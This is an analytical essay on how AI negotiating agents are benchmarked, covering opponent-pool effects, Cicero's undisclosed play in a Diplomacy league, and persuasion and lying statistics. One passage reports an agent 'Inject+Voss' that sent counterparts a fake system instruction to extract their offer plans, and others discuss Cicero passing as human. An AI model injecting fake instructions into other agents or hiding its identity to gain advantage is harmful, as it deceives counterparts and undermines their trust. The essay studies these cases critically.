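The 200 listings where no good deal was possible show how much results can depend on a single opponent. As a seller, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 2.3% of these negotiations, averaged over all five buyers, and in 11.5% of those against o3. Each buyer accounts for a fifth of the average, and a fifth of 11.5 is 2.3, so all of GPT-4.1's below-cost sales were to o3. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sold below cost in 9.5% of negotiations against o3 and 1.9% overall. Without o3, the tournament would have recorded no below-cost sales by either seller.

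Other work with newer models also finds that bargaining strength depends on the pairing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max through 1,440 supply-chain negotiations, with each model as buyer and as seller against the other two. It calls a model's bargaining advantage "relational, not intrinsic". When GPT-5.2 played itself, for example, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains, but that result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would buy from a different seller, because both sides used the same strategy.

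All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. Agreeing every time may have been sensible in those scenarios, but a benchmark like this one could fail to detect an agent that makes people walk away without a deal, as RL+rollouts did.

### Warmth, impasse and the choice of measure

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. Entrants could practise on other scenarios before the final, in which the agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent. The study appeared in PNAS in June 2026, and MIT Sloan puts the total at more than 180,000 negotiations.

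The researchers measured four things. Value claimed is what the agent got for itself. Value created is the total for both sides, which can grow when there are several issues and each side gives way on those it cares about less. Subjective value is the counterpart's impression of the negotiation, which the counterpart reported in a questionnaire afterwards. The fourth was the number of turns to reach agreement.

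The researchers checked a language model's answers to a questionnaire about its impressions against the answers of people who had negotiated with the agents, and found a correlation of 0.54. The two sets of ratings are clearly related, but one accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other.

Warm agents reached deals more often and made better impressions on their counterparts. In the negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value, mainly because they avoided impasse. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points, and their advantage in value created was no longer statistically significant. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made.

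The announcement of the PNAS paper (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes some of the entrants. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport first and then use everything it learned to extract value, and it did well at both. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining.

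The agent "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This would rarely work on a person, but it made Inject+Voss one of the best agents at claiming value. The agent did not win overall because the ranking also counted subjective value, where it placed in the bottom 12%. A ranking based only on value claimed would have rewarded it for exploiting a security hole, even though the competition was meant to find good negotiators.

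The evidence on warmth is weaker than the number of negotiations suggests. GPT-4.5 rated how warm each prompt was, and warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. GPT-4o-mini also played both sides of every negotiation. Another model might respond less to warmth or be more tolerant of aggressive bargaining.

### How the opponent pool can reverse a ranking

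Hard bargaining worked for o3 but failed for "The Art of the Deal", partly because o3 made large concessions after its steep opening. But the ranking of two agents can also reverse when their opponents change, even if neither agent changes its behaviour.

Suppose a hard bargainer earns 8 points against soft opponents, who give in, and 0 against hard ones, who walk away. A moderate bargainer earns 6 against soft opponents and 4 against hard ones. If a share s of the opponents is soft, their average scores are

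- hard bargainer: 8s,
- moderate bargainer: 6s + 4(1 − s) = 4 + 2s.

The hard bargainer leads only if more than two thirds of the opponents are soft (8s > 4 + 2s, where s is the share of soft opponents). It wins 6.4 to 5.6 when 80% are soft and loses 4 to 5 when 50% are.

Running more episodes won't settle which agent is better. A million negotiations with the 80% pool would estimate the averages of 6.4 and 5.6 very precisely, but a principal whose real counterparts are mostly hard would still choose the wrong agent. The four separate scores are more useful than the two averages because anyone can weight them by the mix of counterparts they expect to meet.

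In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business and bought from suppliers who followed one of six scripted behaviours. On average, the choice of model mattered much more than the type of supplier. The share of the bargaining range that the buyer kept varied by 0.204 across models and by 0.051 across supplier types. Even so, a model's rank could differ by as much as 13 places from one supplier type to another. The largest of these moves may exaggerate the differences in performance, because models with similar averages can change places after small shifts in score. A company that buys mostly from one type of supplier would still want the ranking for that type.

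The models in that benchmark also had some choice of supplier. The toughest type made up 48 of the 424 honest suppliers, or 11%, but received only 4.8% of the money spent with honest suppliers. Each of the five easier types received at least 14%. If a benchmark averages over completed purchases, agents can make the test easier by avoiding difficult counterparts. Avoiding them may be a good policy for a real buyer, unless a difficult supplier is the only source of a part the buyer needs.

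An agent trained against the benchmark's own opponents poses a related problem, as the 2017 experiment showed. One safeguard is to test the agent against an opponent it has never met. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters against a new seller, GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high. The buyer reached a deal in 75.0% of negotiations and scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role. Before training, the buyer had scored −0.274. The skill carried over to this one unfamiliar seller, but tests with a larger set of unfamiliar sellers, including some that refuse often, would show how far it extends.

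### Competition for partners

In the tests described so far, agreements hold once they are reached, but in many markets the other side is talking to several rivals and may drop one deal for a better one. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market to study this in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. They built nine kinds of negotiating program, some of which followed hand-written rules, some of which searched or optimised, and some of which had learned from examples or by reinforcement. Each kind played both a shipper with goods to move and a carrier with transport to sell.

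All the shippers bargained with all the carriers at once, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier. It treated shippers as preferring the lowest price and carriers the highest, and left no shipper and carrier who would both rather have been matched with each other. A carrier could therefore negotiate an excellent rate and still go without a contract. A carrier's score was its margin on the contracts it got, a shipper's score was its profit, and anyone without a match scored zero.

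The researchers ran 400 negotiations with the two sides in balance. They then removed two of the nine programs from one side, running 12 negotiations for each of the 36 possible pairs, and did the same for the other side. No program came first in every condition and role. One reinforcement-learning program, which had trained only in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals as a carrier when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. A second version, which had trained against rivals, kept its match rate above 91% throughout, but as a shipper it earned less than any of its eight rivals in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to differences between the inputs it received in training and in the tournament.

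The researchers also entered nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. These lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result doesn't show how a model such as GPT-5.4 would have done. deepseek-r1:70b found a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers often exceeded a 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation, so one of the 32 losses may reflect the equipment more than the model's bargaining.

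Sophisticated agents can look impressive on a benchmark where simple ones would do just as well. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite de Jonge's work on MiCRO, a negotiating strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of an annual competition for negotiating programs by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios. TERMS-Bench guards against this problem by including three simple bargainers that concede at a fixed rate. If a language model can't beat them, it has gained little from reading its counterpart's messages.

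### Several parties at the table

A third or fourth party makes a score harder to interpret, because a deal may depend on a coalition. In a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2023, language models play parties with different stakes who negotiate over several issues. Some parties can be instructed to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. Scores differed widely between generations of models. A 2026 reproduction found that the benchmark's ranking of models was less objective than it first appeared, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues take this as a warning against treating any single negotiation leaderboard as settled. This caution applies especially to multi-party games, because one party that blocks an agreement worsens everyone's result, including that of a party who negotiated well.

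Full-press Diplomacy has seven parties and no binding agreements. In 2025 Duffy and colleagues released *Democratizing Diplomacy*, an open test harness that lets any language model play the full game without extra training. The harness describes the board position in text, and the models exchange messages and submit their orders. The researchers refined this description until a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish a game. Larger models did best. The harness also lets evaluators replay critical moments.

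A model's result in such a game depends on how well it understands a long description of the board, writes legal orders, plans its moves and persuades other players. A new version could rise in the ranking because it reads the map better, even if its diplomacy is unchanged. The result also depends on the other six players, as DORA's did in no-press play. Free messages add to this dependence, since a lie helps only if another player believes it.

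### What artificial opponents do well

The benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Software can run 15,000 negotiations in which every model faces the same 600 listings, and an evaluator can change one instruction and repeat the whole experiment. Large runs also reveal rare failures. GPT-4.1 sold below cost 23 times in 1,000 negotiations, a failure that might easily not have appeared in a study with 50 human buyers.

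Knowing the parties' private values is an equally large advantage, because the evaluator can tell whether parties who failed to agree missed a worthwhile deal or were right to walk away. Most records of real bargaining don't show which it was.

Artificial opponents are also the right choice if the agent will negotiate with other AI agents. GlobeNewswire reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, and in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) AI agents represented both sides in book trades between the company's employees. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers in simulated retail negotiations paid around 2% more when their agent was weaker than the seller's than when the two were equally capable. A fake system instruction is a realistic threat in negotiations between AI agents, and a test with human opponents would be unlikely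 to expose it. The benchmark's models and prompts still have to resemble those in the market. All five models in the Yale study date from 2025, and sellers in late 2026 may be much harder to push below cost.

*PieArena* (2026), which includes more than 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents on business-school cases, makes another argument for matches between models. Fixed exams become too easy as models improve, but in a competition the opponents improve too. However, scores from different dates are hard to compare, because a model can drop in the ranking without getting worse if stronger models join.

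### What a leaderboard should disclose

A leaderboard should name every opponent, with its version and instructions, and give the share of negotiations played against each. For a scripted opponent, it should instead list the rules and the distribution of private values. It should also report results separately for each opponent and each role. Without this breakdown, readers could not have seen that all of GPT-4.1's below-cost sales went to one buyer, or reweighted the hard and moderate bargainers' scores for a different market.

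If agents can choose their partners, the leaderboard should show which partners each agent avoided. It should also show whether any agent trained on the opponents it was later tested against, and include at least one result against an opponent that no participant had encountered before.

The rate at which opponents walk away is the figure most often left unexamined in these benchmarks. It should appear next to the agreement rate, ideally with the rate at which people refuse comparable offers. If the opponents almost never leave, a hard bargainer's high score shows only that it can get good terms from a counterpart who stays.

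## Cicero's forty anonymous games against people

A Diplomacy player can ignore a proposal, accept it and attack anyway, or warn everyone else about the player who made it. In 2022 Meta's researchers exposed Cicero to these responses by entering it in an online league, where its opponents did not know they were negotiating with a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points per game, while seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

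### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero combined a planner much like the one in Diplodocus with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people played on the website webDiplomacy. In each turn, Cicero predicted what the other players would do, planned its own moves, wrote messages to fit the plan and filtered out bad ones. It revised the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

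The predictions started from a network that imitated human moves, given the board and the conversation so far. Such a network is easy to fool. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the network first gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium. England had made no such agreement, but the network now gave that move an 85% chance. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as evidence of one. Rivals could therefore dictate the moves of an agent that simply followed this network.

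Cicero corrected for this with the method described earlier, which balances likeness to human play against expected score. It gave a promise less weight in its predictions if the player who made it stood to gain by breaking it, but it did not try to label messages as true or false.

For its own orders, Cicero chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ × log τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected share of the final score after playing a, given its predictions of the other players' moves, and τ(a) is the probability the imitation network gave a. The researchers set λ to 0.003. With that setting, if the network rated one move a tenth as likely as another, Cicero preferred the less likely move if its expected share was at least 0.7 percentage points higher (0.003 × ln 10 ≈ 0.007).

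The plan then supplied the intent for each message, which consisted of the moves Cicero planned for itself and the moves it hoped for from the listener. For the listener's part, Cicero picked the move that helped it most from among those the listener might plausibly make. If the intent had England supporting France's army into Burgundy, for example, the language model might write to England to ask for that support. (A later section examines how honest this arrangement made Cicero.)

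Many drafts were still poor, so Cicero filtered them. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected 53% of the drafts in the league. A second filter caught messages that contradicted Cicero's own plan. A third compared eight candidate messages by estimating how each would change the listener's moves and Cicero's expected points. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by 10% in relative terms, Cicero discarded the bottom three and picked one of the others at random.

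This last filter comes close to computing V(m), the value of a message, with a model of human players in place of the true P. Simulated games did not predict well how the whole system would do with people. When Cicero sent messages as rapidly as it did in the league, it averaged 50.4% against six agents that imitated human moves and messages, nearly twice its score against real people. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators had learned to associate frequent friendly messages with friendly behaviour, so an agent could exploit them by sending many messages.

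### The league and its results

Cicero played its 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league used a format called blitz, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so that a game took no more than two hours. The site hid usernames during play. Eighty-two people filled the other 240 seats. Thirty-seven of them played Cicero only once, and the two most frequent opponents played it 11 times each.

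The supplement lists every player's average score in these games, which makes it possible to check Cicero's rank at different cut-offs.

| Players counted | Number, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10 |
| More than one game | 46 | 4 |
| Five or more games | 19 | 2 |

Cicero's announced top 10% ranking comes from the middle row. The choice of cut-off makes little difference, since Cicero is in or near the top tenth in all three rows. Six of the nine people above it in the full list had played only one game, and one good game is enough to put someone near the top.

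Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants could play up to six games and only their best three counted, which favoured those who played often. For example, a player who scores 40% in half of their games and nothing in the rest would average 20% over three games, but about 34% over the best three of six. Only six participants played five games or more.

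### One measurement, stated twice

Meta (2022) announced that Cicero had scored more than double the human players' average of 12.4%. Under the scoring rule, Cicero's average determines the human average, so the two results are not independent.

An outright winner takes 100% of the score. Otherwise the players share it by the squares of their centre counts, as described earlier. For instance, if five surviving players hold 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centres, the squares add up to 278, and the player with 12 centres gets 144/278, or 52%. The player with 8 centres gets 23%. Either way, the scores in a game sum to 100%, so Cicero's six opponents must have averaged

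(100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4%.

An agent with an average score of x% has more than double its opponents' average whenever x > 2(100 − x)/6, which simplifies to x > 25. "More than double" therefore means that Cicero scored over 25%.

The human average is also a slightly low baseline, because all of those scores come from games in which Cicero took more than its share. If people of average strength for the league had filled Cicero's seat, all seven players would have averaged 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is still a large advantage. This comparison is more useful because it shows how much better Cicero did than an average player would have done in its place.

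### How precise a 40-game average is

Diplomacy scores vary widely from game to game, so an average over 40 games could be some way from Cicero's long-run average. The supplement's simulated games give an idea of the spread. One weakened version of Cicero also happened to average 25.8%, with a margin of ±1.5 points over 280 games. If that margin is one standard error, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about

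1.5 × √280 ≈ 25 percentage points.

Two other agents, with averages of 23.6% and 32.0%, give 27 and 28 points by the same method. The 37 people who played once had a standard deviation of only 16 points, but most of them did badly, and scores bunched near zero can't vary as much. With 25 points as the assumption for Cicero, the standard error of its league average is

25 / √40 ≈ 4 percentage points.

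A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 18% to 34%. Even the lower end is above 14.3%, so luck probably doesn't explain Cicero's lead over the average player in this league. Cicero's score as a multiple of its opponents' average is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. These figures treat the games as independent, but many opponents played more than once, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

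Small samples also make it hard to rank Cicero against the best players in the league. The one regular player who ranked above it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. With so few games, that 9-point lead has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the player may have been much better than Cicero or no better at all.

Comparing two versions of an agent would take far more games. The table below assumes the same 25-point spread and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

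| True difference in average score | Games needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 100 |
| 5 percentage points | about 400 |
| 2 percentage points | about 2,450 |
| 0.7 percentage points | about 20,000 |

At the league's pace of 40 games in eight weeks, detecting a 5-point difference would take about three years. The last row is the difference between candidate messages that could trigger Cicero's value filter. The filter relied on differences of that size throughout the league, but no realistic number of league games could confirm that one such message was better than another. Brown and colleagues tested changes to Cicero's components mostly in simulation because, as they acknowledge, many more tests with people would have been impractical.

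### Fast games against a mixed field

Blitz gave Cicero an advantage because it could keep up with all six conversations at once. A person who divides five minutes equally among them has 50 seconds for each, whereas Cicero ran each conversation on a separate machine and could produce a message in 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers had noticed that the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, so they had Cicero try to message every other player at the start of each turn for the first two game years.

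*On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this matters a great deal. People tend to write at length to their allies and curtly to players they are about to attack, so a player who stops writing gives away a planned betrayal. Cicero rarely made that mistake. The essay also says that anonymity, one-off games and a known final turn helped Cicero, and predicts that it would not do well in a world championship with full-length turns.

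Much of the essay's case rests on a video of one person playing against six copies of Cicero, which differs from the league. The point about the final turn is also doubtful, since a reader noted in the comments that the copies missed chances to capture centres at the end. The argument about speed is stronger, and the developers partly share it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass without comment, and they describe longer negotiations as a harder test. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team who answered questions through the Reddit account MetaAI_Official, thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes might be hardest, because players would write longer and more complex messages but still expect quick replies.

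Short turns limited Cicero too. To save time, the researchers had it use the full planning method only for the current turn's moves and fill in later turns by imitating people. With longer turns it could have planned more carefully, so the league doesn't show whether slower games would favour Cicero or its opponents.

The strength of Cicero's opponents is also unknown. The league's organisers came from the online Diplomacy community, and the field included both newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments. In a Reddit thread with comments by edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official, one opponent recalled a wide range of skill but nobody whom Diplomacy players would rank among the very best. This opponent described themselves as a weak player and reported finishing ahead of Cicero twice and behind it once.

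That is only one person's impression, but the scores also suggest that the field was uneven. Of the 37 people who played once, 13 scored zero. As with the hard and moderate bargainers earlier, a different mix of opponents could change the result, and 40 games are too few to estimate Cicero's score against strong and weak players separately. The league results therefore support the claim that Cicero played better than most people who enter a blitz league, but they don't show how it would do against six experts.

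The scores also don't show how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its results. In its announcement, Meta attributed a good deal of Cicero's success to conversation and reported that people often favoured working with Cicero over other players. To separate the effect of conversation from that of tactics, the researchers would have needed a comparison in the same league, such as a version of Cicero that made equally good moves but sent poor messages or none.

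### Whether anyone noticed

Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, told the podcast No Priors, in *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, that he had feared players would spot the agent within two to five games and alert the small Diplomacy community. Everyone would then have spent the remaining games trying to work out which player was the bot. The team hoped for perhaps ten usable games and got all 40. Brown suggests that when Cicero wrote something odd, people assumed the player was distracted or drunk.

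The evidence for this is what players happened to write. No in-game message indicated that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. In a chat after one game, a player suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

The players' silence is weak evidence that they suspected nothing, because a player who suspects a bot has little reason to say so and might prefer to exploit the bot quietly. Suppose only one in twenty suspicious players would have said anything during the game. Even if players in a quarter of the 240 seats had been suspicious, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them mentioned it. If half of the suspicious players would have spoken up, the same 5% chance corresponds to suspicion in only about 2.5% of seats. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Hidden usernames also made detection harder, since players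 could not easily connect strange messages from one game to the next.

Asking the players directly would have given a better estimate. A 24-game follow-up, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), did this by having people mark which players they thought were AI.

### Playing without telling the opponents

WebDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents. But the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that an agent was in their game. According to the supplement, they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected disclosure to spoil the measurement of its play because people treat machines differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. If all six opponents single out one player, they can ruin that player's game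 however well it negotiates.

After the experiments, the researchers told all participants about the agent, gave them a way to contact the team, and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations with it. One of the site's owners told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Meta had earned considerable goodwill by modernising the interface. Goff added that the team had been extremely careful to remove personal information from the data.

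None of this fully answers the ethical objection that people should be able to decide beforehand whether to take part in an experiment. Cicero's opponents spent up to two hours a game building trust with something they took for a person. Being able to refuse publication of their messages later did not undo their participation. The site owners could agree to host the research, but they could not consent for each player, and a general notice about AI research is much less specific than telling players that an agent may be in their game.

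The low stakes made the researchers' secrecy easier to defend. Diplomacy players expect strangers to mislead them, and the worst likely outcome was a lost board game and some annoyance. The case for secrecy would be much weaker in a negotiation over someone's wages or rent. The supplement cites a 2018 California law in connection with requirements to disclose bots in commercial and political settings.

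The same laboratory had already tried a compromise in the Diplodocus tournament, where players knew that each game included an agent but not which player it was. Hiding the agent is harder when it has to talk, and Brown argued that the Cicero team could get meaningful results only if players were unaware of it. Had they known, players might have spent much of each five-minute turn testing one another for signs of a machine. The organisers could still have asked everyone who joined the league to accept that some games might include an agent, without saying which ones. That would have given people a choice, but it would also have made them more suspicious in every game.

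Secrecy also limits what the scores can predict. The games measured how people respond to Cicero's messages when they believe a person wrote them. Many commercial agents will negotiate with people who know they are dealing with an AI, and those people may bargain harder, trust less or feel freer to break a promise. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post from the day of Meta's announcement, proposed repeating the study with an explicit warning about the agent, to see whether good players could find its weaknesses or would join forces against it.

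## Separating Cicero's talk from its tactics

Meta's team never tested a silent version of Cicero against people. Writing as MetaAI_Official, the team said that people would find a silent agent frustrating, probably not cooperate with it, and quickly recognise it as an AI. If so, Cicero's messages helped it a lot compared with silence. But even mediocre messages could avoid these problems, so comparing Cicero's messages with mediocre ones would be a better test of its negotiating skill.

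Researchers at the University of Maryland and three other institutions studied the question less directly in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using new games against people and many games among copies of Cicero.

### Twenty wins from 99 seats

The games against people had 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats, so a typical board had three people and four copies of Cicero. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and most games ended after 14 turns. The researchers told players in advance that they would face a computer. Before each round of talks, players entered the moves they were planning, and the software logged the intents behind Cicero's messages. Players also marked the messages they sent and received as truthful or not, and guessed which of the other powers were machines.

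Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so a Cicero would have won about 14 games (24 × 0.59) if all players had been equally skilled. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was very probably the stronger player. Each Cicero seat won 20% of the time and each human seat at most 6%, compared with 14.3% for equally skilled players.

The final positions show the same pattern. Averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 supply centres and people with 3.3. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). The figures for single powers are rough, however, and only five people played England, for example.

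Having about four copies on each board may have helped Cicero. The DORA experiments showed that an agent can do much better among copies that share its habits than among strangers. The copies can't fully explain Cicero's success, since it also did well in the league as the only agent among six people. But the win count still measures moves and messages together.

### Games among copies

To vary the messages while keeping the tactics fixed, the researchers ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The talkers had one of three kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

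- ordinary English, as in the league,
- only messages about moves, which a program picked out by translating English into a notation that records who does what to whom,
- random messages from old human games, matched for sender, recipient and year but unrelated to the position.

Messages about moves had the best results, with 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). The researchers concluded that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

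The interval includes effects large enough to be useful. Seven equal players would average 4.9 centres each, so a gain of 0.9 would improve on that by nearly a fifth. The comparison with France doesn't make such a gain less important, because a skilled player keeps the advantage over many games, while the luck of which country they draw evens out.

A more serious problem is that Cicero's messages went to other copies of Cicero. All seven copies chose their moves with the same planner, so each could probably predict the others fairly well from the board alone. They also discounted promises that the sender stood to gain by breaking, so messages had little left to add. Two copies that need to combine an attack with support may well choose matching roles without exchanging messages. A human ally may expect the roles to be reversed, in which case one message can decide whether the attack succeeds.

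The imitation agents in Meta's own simulations, by contrast, were easier to influence than people are. They trusted frequent friendly messages too much, which exaggerated the value of talk. The measured value of talk therefore depends on how easily it influences the listeners, and the copies were probably harder to influence than people are.

The paper's appendix proposes a more direct test, in which Cicero would play 5 to 10 more games against people but send only messages about moves. A test that small could easily miss a large effect. If the restriction cut Cicero's chance of winning from 83% to 59%, the rate expected from its share of the seats, Cicero would still win at least 8 of 10 games about 15% of the time.

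### Suggestions that changed a plan

The researchers could measure persuasion directly in the games against people. They counted a success when one player suggested a move that was not in the plan the listener recorded before the talks but appeared in the listener's final orders. In the paper's example, Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany goes to Sweden.

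People and Cicero both tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages. Their success rates were as follows.

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's move. The software that detected persuasion had a precision of 0.81 (81% of the cases it flagged were real) and a recall of 0.72 (it found 72% of the real cases). These errors partly cancel, so correcting for both multiplies each rate by 0.81/0.72, or about 1.13. This raises the rate for people from 21.1% to 24% and Cicero's from 10.9% to 12%. The gap would disappear only if the software missed far more of Cicero's successes than of people's.

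Cicero was half as persuasive as a person per suggestion, but it made up for much of the difference by writing more. People received 6,960 messages from Cicero and 2,276 from one another. At the rates above, Cicero changed a person's move about 60 times over the 24 games, and people changed one another's moves about 40 times. On a typical board, each Cicero changed each person's moves about 0.2 times per game, and each person changed each other person's moves a little under 0.3 times, which made Cicero roughly four fifths as persuasive as a person per relationship.

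The measure leaves out much of what negotiators do. Annotators labeling 8,878 utterances from human games to train the software found nothing about moves to record in 4,412 of them. Reassuring an ally who then sticks to a helpful plan doesn't count as persuasion, because no move changed. This may put Cicero at a particular disadvantage, since it suggests moves that the listener might plausibly make, some of which the listener will already have planned. The measure can also count coincidences as persuasion, as when a player thinks of a better move while studying the board and someone else happened to suggest it.

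The bottom of the table's right-hand column, like the top, shows that Cicero seldom changed its own moves at another player's suggestion. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, said that Cicero doesn't react much to what others write, and that its messages are "things a Diplomacy player has said before". Many suggestions serve the sender at the listener's expense, so ignoring them isn't necessarily bad play. Success rates don't measure what each suggestion was worth to Cicero, so we can't tell from them whether it ignored the right ones.

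### Players who knew about the bots

People may also have rejected Cicero's suggestions because they thought a machine had made them. After the first turn, their guesses about which players were machines had an average F-score of 0.58, and by the end of the game it had risen to 0.81. The F-score combines precision, here the share of suspected players who really were Cicero, with recall, the share of Ciceros the player suspected:

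F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

People who had met Cicero in an earlier game did better than newcomers, whose average still reached 0.77 by the end.

Like the win count, these scores need a baseline. On a board with three people and four Ciceros, each person faces six other players, four of them machines. Someone who tossed a coin for each would have a precision of about two thirds and a recall of one half, for an F-score of about 0.57. Someone who labeled all six as machines would score 0.80. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 may reflect real detection, but it could also come from players becoming more willing to suspect everyone. In the survey after the games, players agreed in only 12 of 42 responses that they could identify all the AIs.

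The players' lies are better evidence that they treated Cicero differently. By their own labels, people told 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. The researchers reported these as 3.7% and 0.6%, which suggests that people lied to Cicero six times as often. But both percentages are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another. Dividing by the number of messages to each kind of recipient gives

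- lies to Cicero: 273 / 5,151 = 5.3%,
- lies to people: 45 / 2,276 = 2.0%.

People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often per message. (The two denominators add up to 32 more than 7,395, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.)

The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. Another possible reason is that Cicero was usually winning. Players have the most reason to lie to someone they plan to attack, and the strongest power is a natural target. Comparing lies to Cicero with lies to people in equally strong positions would help separate these explanations.

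An article in The Conversation predicted that opponents who knew Cicero would never betray them could easily take advantage of it. The 24 games don't fully test this prediction, because the players knew about the bots but did not think they were honest. They suspected Cicero's messages of being lies more often than they suspected one another's (described in a later section). Still, their extra lies were not enough to stop Cicero from winning.

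The games also do not show that Meta's team was wrong to hide Cicero's identity in the league. Six opponents who knew about the agent could have ganged up on it, but three people who discover that they are playing four agents cannot do the same. A game with one announced Cicero against six people would be a harder test.

### Advice, silence and excuses

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser in 12 games with 41 players, who made the final decisions themselves. Each turn, a random draw decided whether a player saw suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players with suggested moves did slightly better than those with no advice, and players with both did best. Suggested messages alone had a negative effect.

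This pattern suggests that Cicero's messages are useful mainly in support of its own plans, but the evidence is weak. The effects were small, with receiving no advice having a coefficient of about −0.05 supply centres per turn. Experienced players accepted only 3.4% of the suggested messages and novices 6.3%, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of reading advice and then writing something else. Redrawing the advice condition each turn also makes it hard to detect slower benefits of talk, such as trust that helps a player several turns later.

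Cicero also played as an opponent in these 12 games and won eight. If the 41 players filled 41 of the 84 seats and Cicero filled the rest, equal skill would have given it about six wins, so this result alone is weak evidence that Cicero was the better player.

Language models can play with or without messages more easily than people can. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports games, run in the test harness described earlier, in which o3 and Kimi-K2 each played France against six copies of a smaller model. The score combines supply centres, how long the player survives and how early it wins. With messages, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a difference well within chance. Without messages, it led by 3.1 points, which was statistically significant. Other players remained friendly towards o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers wondered whether good relationships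 had made it reluctant to take its allies' territory.

A significant lead for o3 in one condition and an insignificant lead in the other don't establish that messages made the difference. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points for the lead with messages and 1.3 for the lead without. The lead changed by about 2.5 points between conditions, which is less than the change's standard error of about 2.8. A real effect would be striking, since it would mean that successful diplomacy held a strong player back.

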